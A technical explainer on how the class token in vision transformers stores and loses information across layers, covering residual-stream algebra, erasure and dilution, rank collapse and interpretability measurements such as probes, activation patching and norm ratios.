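# How the [CLS] token in vision transformers carries information across layers, and how attention and MLP updates can mix it away

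## The class token, the residual stream and the parts of a block

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and passes the tokens through a stack of layers in which they exchange information. Many vision transformers add one more token that doesn't represent a patch. This class token, written [CLS], starts as a learned vector and gathers information about the image as it passes through the layers. The model uses the token's final value to predict what the image shows. Every layer adds something to the token, so information it gathered early may remain at the end or may be obscured by later additions. Even if the information remains, the model may not use it.

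The class token came from language processing. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a transformer for text, put a special symbol at the front of every input and used its final vector to summarize the whole text for classification. The paper warned that this vector is not a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning, so the token becomes a summary through training rather than because of its position. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* and kept the token, mainly to stay as close as possible to the text design. When they first tried averaging the patch tokens instead, the model performed very poorly, but they traced the whole gap to the learning rate. Many current models pool (average) their patch tokens instead of using a class token.

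### One image through ViT-B/16

ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size of the original model, with patches 16 pixels wide. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels gives a 14 × 14 grid, or 196 patches. In general, an image of height $H$ and width $W$ with patches of side $P$ gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, and a learned matrix maps them to a vector of $D = 768$ dimensions. The two figures match by coincidence, as ViT-Large uses 1,024 dimensions for the same patches. The model then adds a learned position vector to each patch token, because the network has no other information about where each patch was in the image.

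The class token goes in front of the patch tokens and gets its own position vector. This gives a table $Z_0$ with 197 rows and 768 columns, with the class token in row 0. Twelve blocks process the table one after another, and each returns a table of the same shape. After the last block, the model takes row 0, normalises it, and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per class. This gives one score, or logit, for each class, and the highest score is the prediction. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a classifier with one hidden layer during pre-training and replaced it with this single linear layer for fine-tuning.

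### What a block does

A block has an attention step and an MLP step. With $Z_{\ell-1}$ for the table that enters block $\ell$, the two steps are

$$Z'_\ell = Z_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(Z_{\ell-1}))$$

$$Z_\ell = Z'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(Z'_\ell))$$

Here MSA is multi-head self-attention, MLP is a multilayer perceptron (a small two-layer network), and LN is LayerNorm. $Z'_\ell$ is the table halfway through the block. The first term on each right-hand side is the identity shortcut, which passes the old table on unchanged, and the second is the update.

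LayerNorm works on one token at a time. For a token $x$ with 768 entries it computes their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and returns

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and a tiny constant in the denominator (left out here) prevents division by zero. Doubling every entry of $x$ leaves the output the same, so the attention and MLP steps see the direction of a token but not its overall size. In the equations above LayerNorm touches only the copy that goes into the update, an arrangement called pre-normalisation. The original text transformer normalised the sum instead, which rescales the stored content at every step. In a ViT the stored vector reaches the end of the stack without any such rescaling, and one last LayerNorm acts on it just before the classifier.

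The class token and the patches share the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$, but LayerNorm treats them differently. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* measured the cosine similarity between class and patch tokens (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) across 1,000 images in DINOv2, a model trained without labels. Self-attention raised the similarity markedly, and the LayerNorm in front of attention cut it sharply. In the standard DINOv2 and in DeiT-III, which learns from labels, the similarity fell below zero, while patches stayed similar to one another. LayerNorm separated the class token from the patches most in the early blocks and near the end. Some dimensions hold large values only in the class token and others only in patches, which probably explains how one shared set of per-dimension weights can push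 the two kinds of token apart.

Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. ViT-B/16 has 12 attention heads per block, and each head computes three vectors of 64 numbers from every normalised token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. For the class token, head $h$ compares the class query with the keys of all 197 tokens, its own included, and turns the results into positive weights that sum to one:

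$$\alpha^h_{0j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q^h_0 \cdot k^h_j}{\sqrt{64}}\right)$$

The head then takes the average of the values under these weights. An output matrix $W_O^h$ maps each head's average back to 768 dimensions, and the update to the class token is the sum over heads:

$$a_\ell = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^h \sum_{j=0}^{196} \alpha^h_{0j}\, v^h_j$$

Patches get their updates by the same formula, each with its own query.

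The MLP acts on each token separately. It expands the normalised token from 768 to 3,072 numbers, applies a smooth non-linear function called GELU to each number, and maps the result back to 768. It can recombine what the token already holds or cancel some of it. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, limited how much information attention could add to each patch. With attention removed altogether, a small ViT that averages its patches still classified 69.2% of validation images correctly on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 78.2% for the ordinary version. If the model had used a class token instead of averaging, it would have given every image the same answer, because a class token receives information from the image only through attention.

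### The residual stream as a shared channel

Because each step adds to what is already there, the class token at the end is a plain sum. If $c_0$ is its starting vector, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the attention and MLP updates it receives in block $\ell$, then

$$c_{12} = c_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

The class token's residual stream is the running total of one starting vector and 24 updates. The sum is exact, but its terms are not independent, because each update depends on the total when the model computes it.

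*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector, so a late layer can directly read what an early layer added. Different layers can also use different directions in the 768-dimensional space, which lets the stream carry several signals at once. Its capacity is limited, though. Each of the twelve MLPs in ViT-B/16 has 3,072 hidden units, four times the number of dimensions in the stream, and the attention heads write to the same stream.

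Elhage and colleagues developed the residual-stream description for small language models without MLPs, and they set LayerNorm aside. On their account, information that a layer adds persists until another layer deletes it. In a ViT, however, LayerNorm divides by the size of the whole sum, so large later additions can shrink an old signal in the next step's input even when nothing has cancelled it. Murphy adopts the description for vision transformers and gives each patch its own stream. A model with a class token has 197 parallel streams, and attention is the only link between them.

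### Where image content enters and where it stops mattering

The starting vector $c_0$ is the same for every image because it is the sum of the learned class embedding and the learned position vector for row 0, neither of which depends on the pixels. All image content in the class token must therefore arrive through attention, and the MLPs can only transform it afterwards. In the first block the class query is also the same for every image, so any difference in what the token receives comes from the keys and values of the patches. Patches can get image content from the class token only from block 2 on, because the class token they attend to in block 1 is still $c_0$.

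*Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (2024) shows the same starting condition in an experiment on token sequences rather than images. A linear classifier that had to sort sequences into two groups from the [CLS] vector scored 50% before the first layer, which is chance. Averaged over the twelve layers, its accuracy was 95% on ordinary test sequences and between 64% and 75% on test sets that differed from the training data.

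At the end of the network, the classifier reads only row 0 and ignores the other 196 rows. The patch tokens that enter the last block still matter because the class token attends to their keys and values one final time. Their own updates within that block don't affect the prediction, so the model could skip the last MLP for every patch token. Replacing a patch token after the last attention step can't change the output either, so an experiment that finds no effect there reflects the architecture rather than anything the model learned. All of this assumes that the class token is the only output, unlike in DINOv2, which also trains its patch tokens with a separate loss.

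### Five measuring tools

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the class tokens from one layer of a frozen network. It tests whether a linear rule can recover some property, usually the image's label, from the class token at that layer. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) compares probes on the class token with probes on the average of all tokens at each layer, which helps to show which tokens and layers hold information about the label. High accuracy does not establish that the network uses the property. Many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions in the representation space, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sets out formally, and the model may use none of those directions.

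Class projection applies the model's own final classifier to the class token from an intermediate block, as if the network ended there, so it needs no training. Language-model researchers call this the logit lens. It tests whether the token already expresses a class in the form that the output layer uses. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, score the result by the rank of the correct class. With 1,000 classes, a correct class ranked below 50 others scores 0.95, so the score can be high even when the prediction is wrong. Their printed formula multiplies the raw token by the classifier matrix without applying the final LayerNorm. Including LayerNorm can change the order of the classes because it weights each dimension differently. With or without LayerNorm, a low score may mean that the class information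 is absent or that the token holds it in another form.

Activation patching means changing a model's internal state and observing what happens to the output. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) ran an object-counting ViT on an image with two objects and on a copy with one object removed. They then copied the class token at a chosen layer from one run into the other and ran the remaining layers. If copying the token from the two-object run changes the answer from 1 to 2, the token held information about the count that later layers use.

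Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that copying a state from the intact run into the altered one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary to keep the answer. If two components can each produce the answer, corrupting only one of them changes nothing. This may happen with the class token, because the patch tokens may hold the same information and attention can supply it again. Patching one place at a time can also miss effects that depend on two places together, and *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) identifies exactly which interactions it misses in idealised cases.

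Token shuffling exchanges class tokens between the images in a batch at one layer, so that each image continues with another image's token. This tests whether the rest of the network needs the image-specific content that the token holds at that point. *Lab Note* (2026), a post on a researcher's personal site, describes a version with random batches of 128 images. A random shuffle leaves one of the 128 tokens in place on average. Each image still receives a normal class token for that layer, so the test is gentler than setting the token to zero. Unchanged accuracy therefore shows only that another image's token served as well as the image's own, and the network may still need a class token.

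Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers without reference to labels or outputs. Put the class tokens of $n$ images at one layer into a table $X$ with $n$ rows, do the same for another layer to get $Y$, and subtract the mean of each column. In its linear form the score is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1, and it equals 1 when the two layers arrange the images in the same way up to rotation and overall scale. CKA answers whether the pattern of similarities among images has changed between two depths. It cannot identify what that pattern encodes, and two layers can score high while a small but important signal has gone missing. For the class token it is undefined at the input, where all $n$ rows are equal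 and subtracting the mean leaves a table of zeros.

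## When a signal stored in the token survives later updates

Suppose that by block 4 of ViT-B/16, the class token encodes that the image contains fur. The remaining eight blocks will add sixteen updates to the token before the classifier reads it. Whether the classifier can still use the information about fur depends on how those updates relate to the direction that encodes it.

### Unrolling the residual stream

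Write $c_k$ for the class token after block $k$, and $L$ for the number of blocks. The sum that makes up the residual stream can start at block $k$ instead of at the input:

$$c_L = c_k + \sum_{\ell=k+1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

He, Zhang and colleagues derived this identity for convolutional networks in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016). They point out that without shortcuts, the final state is a long product of matrices applied to the input, so every layer transforms all of the old content.

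To follow a single signal, choose a direction $u$ of length 1 and split the token into a part along $u$ and a part $r$ perpendicular to it, so that $c_k = s\,u + r$. The number $s$ is the size of the signal. In the example it would be high for images with fur and low for the rest. Projecting the sum onto $u$ gives

$$u \cdot c_L = s + \sum_{\ell=k+1}^{L} u \cdot (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

The old signal appears here at full size, and an update changes the total only if it has a component along $u$ itself.

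Whether the information survives depends on how later updates vary with $s$. Suppose that images with $s = 5$ receive later updates that add up to −5 along $u$, while images with $s = 0$ receive nothing along $u$. Both groups end at 0 along $u$, so that direction no longer separates them.

### The gain along a direction

Each attention or MLP step turns a token $x$ into $x + F(x)$, where $F$ includes the LayerNorm in front of the step. A small change $\delta$ in the token becomes a change of about $\delta + J\delta$ after the step. $J$ is the Jacobian of $F$, the matrix of derivatives of every output entry with respect to every input entry. With $n$ steps after block $k$, the fraction of a small change along $u$ that is still along $u$ at the end is

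$$g = u^\top (I + J_n) \cdots (I + J_2)(I + J_1)\, u$$

This number is the gain. A gain of 1 means the signal arrives at its original size, 0 means none of it remains along $u$, and a negative gain means it arrives with its sign reversed.

In the simplest case, every step only rescales the signal, so $J_i u = \lambda_i u$ and the gain is the product of the factors $1 + \lambda_i$. A step with $\lambda = 0$ leaves the signal unchanged, and one with $\lambda = -0.2$ removes a fifth of it. More generally, $J_i u$ also has components in other directions, and a later step can bring some of that content back to $u$. Expanding the product of the factors $I + J_i$ gives $I + \sum_i J_i$ plus products of two or more $J_i$. The identity term is the contribution of the shortcuts alone, and the other terms are the contributions that pass through at least one update.

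LayerNorm makes the Jacobians depend on the length of the token. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that the derivative of the normalisation is proportional to $1/\mathrm{rms}(x)$, where rms is the root mean square of the token's entries. If the token doubles in length and keeps its direction, $J$ halves. Later updates then respond less to a stored signal, but they also change it less.

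The formula for $g$ holds only for small changes, so for a large signal it is safer to run the network with and without the signal and compare the results. The formula also treats the patches as fixed. From block 2 on, a change in the class token can pass into the patches and return later, so a full calculation needs one Jacobian for all 197 tokens.

### Erasure, dilution, interference and re-encoding

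Later updates erase the signal when they subtract an amount proportional to it along $u$, which pushes the gain towards zero. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) define erasure as happening when one component writes a vector into the residual stream, later components use it, and another component then reads the vector and subtracts it.

Dilution leaves the signal alone and makes the rest of the token longer. If we set aside the subtraction of the mean and the learned weights, LayerNorm rescales every token to length $\sqrt{D}$, so the next step sees a signal of size

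$$\sqrt{D}\,\frac{s}{\lVert c \rVert}$$

The fraction $s/\lVert c \rVert$ is the signal's share of the token. It falls whenever the token grows and $s$ does not.

Interference occurs when updates add content along $u$ that is unrelated to the signal. For example, if updates also write along the fur direction in response to grass in the background, the total along $u$ becomes $s$ plus an amount that varies with the grass.

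In re-encoding, a step reads the signal along $u$ and writes its content along another direction $v$. The token then holds two copies, unless a later step erases the original.

How much later updates damage the signal depends on what reads it. The classifier and the attention heads and MLP units in later blocks are fixed readers, because training has already set their weights. A new probe can be trained to read the signal along a different direction and at a different scale.

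| Outcome | Fixed later reader | Newly trained linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Fails as the gain approaches zero | Fails too, unless a copy exists elsewhere in the token |
| Dilution | May fail, because the signal is weaker than the reader's weights expect | Succeeds by using larger weights |
| Interference | Fails when the unrelated content outweighs the signal | Succeeds if it can find a direction that avoids the unrelated content |
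| Re-encoding | Fails if the original copy has gone | Succeeds if the new form is linear |

A linear probe can still recover a signal that has only been rescaled, because weights ten times as large compensate for a signal at a tenth of its size. The same is true of partial erasure without noise. With interference, recovery depends on which directions the unrelated content affects. Suppose that grass adds the same amount along $u$ and along a second direction that holds nothing else. A new probe can learn to subtract the second component from the first and recover the signal, but a fixed reader that uses only $u$ cannot. If the unrelated content varies independently in every direction that carries the signal, no linear probe can remove it.

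### A worked example in 768 dimensions

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from a trained model. A class token of length 10 holds a signal of size 5, so the signal's share is 0.50. Ten blocks then add twenty updates, each of length 10, in random directions perpendicular to one another. Random directions in 768 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular to the token itself, so by Pythagoras its new length is about

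$$\sqrt{10^2 + 20 \times 10^2} \approx 45.8$$

The signal's share falls to 5/45.8, or 0.11, but the interference is much smaller than this drop suggests. A random vector of length 10 typically has a component of $10/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.36$ along $u$. Twenty such components with random signs add up to about $\sqrt{20} \times 0.36 \approx 1.6$.

Suppose the signal is +5 for images with fur and −5 for images without, and a reader uses only the sign of the total along $u$. If the interference follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.6, the reader makes about one mistake per thousand images. A new probe may do better if the twenty directions are the same for every image and only the amounts vary. It can then use only the part of $u$ perpendicular to all twenty, which has about 99% of the length of $u$.

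A small correction now replaces the random updates. In each of the ten blocks, one step reads the component along $u$ and subtracts 20% of it. The gain over all ten blocks is $0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$, which leaves 0.54 of the original 5. The lengths of these corrections add up to only about 4.5, compared with 200 for the random updates. With interference of 1.6, the reader that checks the sign is now wrong for about 37% of images.

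Structured updates therefore do far more damage than much longer random ones. The same is true of updates that share a direction without targeting the signal. Twenty updates of length 10 that all point the same random way bring the token to a length of about 200 and cut the signal's share to 0.025. They also typically add about 7.2 along $u$, which is more than the signal itself. If that amount is the same for every image, a new probe can subtract it as a constant. Training shapes the updates of a real network, so the random case is a baseline, not a prediction.

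### What the shortcut guarantees

The shortcut guarantees that one path through the network has weight one. He and colleagues showed that this holds for the training signal as well as for the content. For a loss $E$ and a state $x_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_\ell} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial x_L}\left(1 + \frac{\partial}{\partial x_\ell}\sum_{i=\ell}^{L-1} F(x_i)\right)$$

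The 1 comes from the shortcuts. If each shortcut multiplied its input by a number $\lambda$, the product of all the $\lambda$s would replace the 1. He and colleagues tested such changes on a convolutional network with 110 layers and 54 shortcuts, for which $\lambda = 0.5$ gives a product of about $6 \times 10^{-17}$. The ordinary network had 6.61% error on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Halving both the shortcut and the update raised the error to 12.35%, and halving only the shortcut raised it above 20%. Putting a learned linear map on every shortcut gave 12.22%. The network with learned maps could have learned to behave like the ordinary one, so the researchers attributed its higher error to harder optimisation.

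Their baseline still applied a non-linear function after each addition, so its shortcut path did not pass the signal on entirely unchanged. Moving the normalisation and the non-linearity into the update branch, much as a ViT does with LayerNorm, reduced the error from 6.61% to 6.37%, and from 5.93% to 5.46% in a 164-layer network. All these experiments measured how well the networks trained, without tracking specific content through the layers.

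The shortcut does not protect a signal from later writes. If the weights of the other paths add up to −1, they cancel the shortcut's weight of 1 and the gain is zero. He and colleagues argued that the gradient is unlikely to vanish, because the second term in the bracket cannot in general equal −1 for every image in a batch. Their argument is about the gradient as a whole. Along one direction in a 768-dimensional space, the architecture allows a response close to −1 for most images, which is what erasure requires. The same gain applies to the gradient, which passes back through the transposes of the same matrices. If the network erases $u$ on the way forward, the loss gives earlier blocks little training signal along $u$.

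### Attention without shortcuts or MLPs

Attention takes weighted averages, and repeated averaging makes tokens more alike. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) proved how quickly this can happen in a network with only attention layers. For a table $X$ with one token per row, the paper defines $\mathrm{res}(X)$ as what remains after subtracting from every row the single vector that best fits all the rows. It is zero when all tokens are identical, and the table then has rank one.

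The theorem assumes that the network has no shortcuts and no MLPs. It also assumes a limit $\beta$ on the size of the weights: for every head in every layer, $\lVert W_{QK} \rVert_1 \lVert W_h \rVert_{1,\infty} \le \beta$. Here $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices, and $W_h$ combines the value and output matrices. Let $\rho_0$ be the size of $\mathrm{res}(X)$ for the input table, measured in the $1,\infty$ norm, and $\rho_L$ its size after $L$ layers. With $H$ heads per layer and $d_{qk}$ dimensions in a query, set $\kappa = 4\beta H / \sqrt{d_{qk}}$. The theorem then states that

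$$\rho_L \le \kappa^{(3^L-1)/2}\, \rho_0^{\,3^L}$$

The subscript 1 denotes the largest column sum of absolute entries, and the subscript $1,\infty$ denotes the geometric mean of that sum and the largest row sum of absolute entries.

The exponent contains a 3 because differences between tokens enter the calculation three times. They affect the attention scores through both the queries and the keys, and the resulting weights then act on values that also differ. When the differences are small, each layer roughly cubes them. If $\kappa$ is 1 and the differences start at 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and about $7 \times 10^{-9}$ after three.

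The bound guarantees collapse when $4\beta H < \sqrt{d_{qk}}$ and the tokens start out similar enough. In ViT-B/16, which has 12 heads of 64 dimensions, the first condition holds when $\beta$ is below 1/6. Dong and colleagues call the condition pessimistic because they saw collapse in practice even when it was far from being met.

Under collapse, the class token would become identical to every patch token. Without a shortcut, its old content survives a layer only to the extent that tokens attend to it, and the averaging soon spreads this content evenly. The vector that all tokens share could still differ between images, though. The theorem concerns differences between the tokens of one input, so it doesn't directly bound the loss of a signal along $u$.

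With shortcuts, content can skip any layer. The network contains $\binom{L}{l} H^l$ paths that pass through exactly $l$ attention heads, including one path that skips them all. Dong and colleagues proved that infinitely many settings of the weights keep the differences between tokens from shrinking, even at unlimited depth. In their simplest example, every value matrix is zero, so attention adds nothing. Their proof establishes that a signal can survive in a network with shortcuts, but not that it does in a trained one, and they left a tight lower bound as an open problem. MLPs loosen the upper bound by a factor that depends on how far they can stretch differences between tokens, so they can slow the collapse, while LayerNorm does not prevent it.

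The researchers also removed the shortcuts from three text models, BERT, Albert and XLNet, and all of them collapsed rapidly. The MLPs did not seem to help, but their inputs were unlike those they had trained on. In small transformers that kept their shortcuts, paths through a single head reached over 80% accuracy on a memorisation task, while long paths did little better than guessing. If this also holds for a ViT, most of the information in the final class token has passed through only a few attention heads.

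### Direct evidence of erasure in language models

The most direct evidence of erasure comes from experiments on language models. A text token starts out holding the identity of a word and must end up predicting the next word, so clearing its early content may be useful. Removing what the class token gathers is less obviously useful, because that token starts with no image content. These experiments show that trained transformers can erase content from the residual stream, but they don't measure how often this happens to a class token.

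Janiak and colleagues studied a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional stream. They tracked each component's output $b$ through the stream using the ratio $x \cdot b / \lVert b \rVert^2$, which is 1 when the state $x$ contains all of $b$ and 0 when it contains none. For one attention head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 until the third layer's attention step, where it dropped to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction, together removing about 90.7% of the first head's output. When the researchers hid this output from the six heads' value inputs but left it in the stream, the ratio stayed at 0.91. The six heads were therefore responding to the signal itself, as a gain near zero requires. This is strong causal evidence, but it covers only one head in a small model.

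The same erasure made direct logit attribution, a common way of explaining predictions, give misleading results. The method multiplies a component's output by the model's output matrix, as if nothing later in the network changed that output. The first-layer head appeared to raise the scores of words such as "bottom" and "Church", but this apparent effect stayed the same when the head received unrelated text. Class projection can be misleading in a similar way for a vision transformer, because a class direction visible at an early block may be gone by the last one.

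In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) found signs that MLPs erase information. Some MLP neurons in the OPT models (125 million to 66 billion parameters) activate only for one word or a few variants of it. Over 80% of these neurons add a vector to the stream that points away from the word that triggered them. One neuron in the largest model responds to forms of "school", promotes "girl", "boy" and "district", and suppresses "school". Voita and colleagues contrast this explicit removal with the earlier view that later updates merely obscure the current word. Their measure compares directions in the weights, so it does not show how much of the word's identity is lost from the stream.

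Probes trained separately for each layer can also fail. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to recover the current token and its neighbours. At the last token of a name or of a word split into several tokens, accuracy for the current and previous tokens dropped sharply in the early layers, which did not happen at other tokens. Dilution alone cannot explain this drop, because each probe could adapt to the scale of its layer. Re-encoding might explain it, because the probes learned from ordinary text and the model may store the same information differently at the ends of names. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model replaces the separate pieces with a representation of the whole name.

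Massive activations are the largest and simplest case of cancellation. They are a few entries of a token that grow to hundreds or thousands of times the usual size. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced them through the Llama and Qwen language models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 attention and MLP steps, step 4 writes the huge values and the shortcuts carry them through most of the model. The steps that follow typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to these entries, until step 62 adds nearly the same huge values with the opposite sign and cancels them almost entirely.

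### Why similarity to the whole stream is weaker evidence

Several studies compare each update with the whole residual stream instead of following one signal. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the cosine similarity between updates and the stream in Llama 3.1 70B. The similarity was briefly positive, then mostly negative for the rest of the first half of the network, and turned positive again near the middle. They interpret negative values as erasing features and positive values as strengthening them. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found the same switch from negative to positive in Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

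The cosine between an update and the whole stream doesn't show what the update erased. Suppose a token is $5u + 5v$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular, and an update adds $-5u + 5v$. The cosine is zero, but the update has removed everything along $u$. An update can also have a cosine of −1 without hurting a newly trained probe, because it shrinks all of the old content by the same factor. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that the measure misses new features written in the same update.

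*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) separated a word's original embedding from everything that context had added in GPT-2 Medium. The embedding's length stayed at about 3.1, while the context part grew from 6.3 to 9.7, and the cosine between the two was about −0.35. Balogh reads this as context overwriting the word's identity. On these averages, the full vector's component along the embedding in the last layer is about 3.1 − 0.35 × 9.7 = −0.3, so almost none of the embedding would be left. However, Balogh describes the MLP inputs as vectors taken after LayerNorm, which rescales them. Subtracting a full-size embedding from a rescaled vector can produce a negative cosine even if the network has erased nothing.

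### Dilution and re-encoding in trained networks

It is easier to establish that the residual stream grows. At the start of training, normalisation fixes the size of each step's input, so every update has the same expected length. The stream therefore grows with depth, and each new update changes its direction less. Csordás and colleagues note that a model could compensate with larger weights in later layers, but weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, discourages this. In Llama 3.1 70B, the stream grew faster than the updates, whose relative size dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. This growth dilutes early signals, but it also leaves the middle and later updates less able to change the token's direction.

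Replacing the plain sum with a weighted average of earlier outputs can limit the growth. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that this change cut the average largest hidden value in a small language model from 97.9 to 38.9. Part of that drop is automatic, since a weighted average cannot exceed its largest input.

*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) tests re-encoding in small transformers that sort sequences. The researchers let the first MLP read the first attention update, then deleted that update from the stream. Across 17 models, at least 98.5% of predictions stayed the same, because the MLP had already written what later steps needed in another form. The researchers also deleted the first MLP's own output just before the final readout. In 12 of the models, at least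 91% of predictions stayed the same, but in the other five only 2% to 47% did, because the output layer still needed the content that the first MLP had written. Models with the same architecture can therefore differ in which copy of a signal they use.

### Signs of survival in vision transformers

Vision transformers also contain updates that oppose the existing stream. *Revisiting Residual Connections* (2025) splits each update into a part parallel to the stream and a part perpendicular to it. The parallel part rescales existing content and, in the networks studied, can come to oppose it. By itself, this part multiplies every stored signal by the same factor, so it cannot erase one signal while keeping another. To erase signals selectively, an update needs the perpendicular part, which can remove content along $u$ while adding content in other directions.

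Some content in the class token survives later updates. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, trained a ViT-Small on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. A few entries of its class token became very large in the early layers, grew for a few more layers and then persisted. In networks without shortcut connections, such entries still appeared early but mostly did not propagate. Setting the four largest entries to zero in a smaller ViT reduced its accuracy from 71.9% to 59.4%, while zeroing four random entries reduced it only to 71.7%.

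These entries may not hold information about the image. Fahradyan and colleagues summarise earlier work on language models, which found that replacing massive activations with their average over many inputs barely affected performance. If the same is true of the class token, the entries act as constants. Their persistence then shows that the shortcut can carry a large value through many blocks, but is no evidence that an image-specific signal survives. They would also shrink such a signal, because LayerNorm divides the whole token by a length determined mostly by the large entries.

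*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives an example that depends on the image. A feature that responds only to Granny Smith apples appears in layer 9, combines colour and shape, and remains until the final layer, where it contributes most to the classification. Strongly connected features in neighbouring layers often had similar directions, as expected if shortcuts preserve them. However, similar directions alone cannot rule out that a later step wrote the same content again along the same direction.

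## How much of the token travels through the identity shortcut

The class token leaves every attention or MLP step as the sum of its old value and an update, so comparing the two terms gives a rough idea of how much the token keeps. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*. For a token $x$ that enters a step with update $F(x)$, they computed

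$$R = \frac{\lVert x \rVert}{\lVert F(x) \rVert}$$

A ratio of 10 means that the shortcut delivers a vector ten times as long as the update.

### A reversal halfway through the network

In a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, the class token had a higher ratio than the patch tokens in the first half of the network and a lower one in the second half, so early blocks mostly change the patch tokens and late blocks mostly change the class token. Ratios were much higher throughout than in ResNet-50, a convolutional network that also has shortcuts. In a ViT-B/32, which uses patches 32 pixels wide, the class token also hardly changed in the first few layers and then changed rapidly, mostly through the MLPs.

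In an appendix, Raghu and colleagues report cosine similarities that they take as confirmation. According to their text, the output of late blocks is very similar to the shortcut for patches, and the opposite holds for the class token. However, a long vector plus a short one always points in nearly the same direction as the long one. If the update is perpendicular to the token, the cosine between the token before and after the step is $R/\sqrt{1+R^2}$, or 0.995 for a ratio $R$ of 10. The caption instead describes a comparison between the shortcut and the update, which would be separate evidence, so it is unclear how much the cosines add to the ratios.

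The ratio also covers only one step, and the effects of many steps compound. Six blocks contain 12 steps. Suppose every update is perpendicular to both the current token and the token that entered the first block. With a ratio of 10 at each step, the token leaving the sixth block has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the one that entered the first. With a ratio of 2, the similarity is only 0.26.

### A learned constant can produce a high ratio

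Raghu and colleagues captioned their figure "Most information in ViT passes through skip connections", but a norm ratio can't establish this because it measures length, not information. The difference is clearest for the class token in block 1, where the attention step's shortcut carries only the learned starting vector $c_0$ and therefore no information about the image, whatever the ratio is.

In later blocks, the token is partly constant and partly specific to the image. We can write it as $c_\ell = \bar{c}_\ell + d_\ell$, where $\bar{c}_\ell$ is the average class token over many images and $d_\ell$ is one image's deviation from it. Only $d_\ell$ can distinguish images. In a hypothetical example, $\bar{c}_\ell$ has length 10, $d_\ell$ has length 0.5, and the next update has length 1, including a part of length 0.8 that varies between images. The ratio of the token's length to the update's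 length is about 10, which suggests that the update changes almost nothing. For the image-specific parts, the ratio is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.6, so the update adds more image information than the token already held. Raghu and colleagues report the ratio only for whole vectors, so their result is consistent with either a token that preserves early image content or one that preserves mostly a constant.

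An experiment by Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, favours the view that the shortcut carries a constant, the same for every image. They ran a trained ViT-B/16 with the patches attending only to one another in blocks 1 to 11. Separately, they passed the class token through the network without patches, so its value didn't depend on the image. They inserted this value at block 12 and let the class token and patches attend to each other there. Without retraining, the model classified 78.61% of ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 84.20% normally. The shortcut into block 12 carried no image information in this test, so the token must have collected nearly everything it needed in that block.

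Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that the class token captures global information mostly at the last layer. The experiment supports a weaker claim, that the last block can supply most of this information. In a normal run, the token might already hold some of it, which the last attention step then duplicates. The missing 5.6 points could come from image content in the token, or from patches that normally use the class token in earlier blocks.

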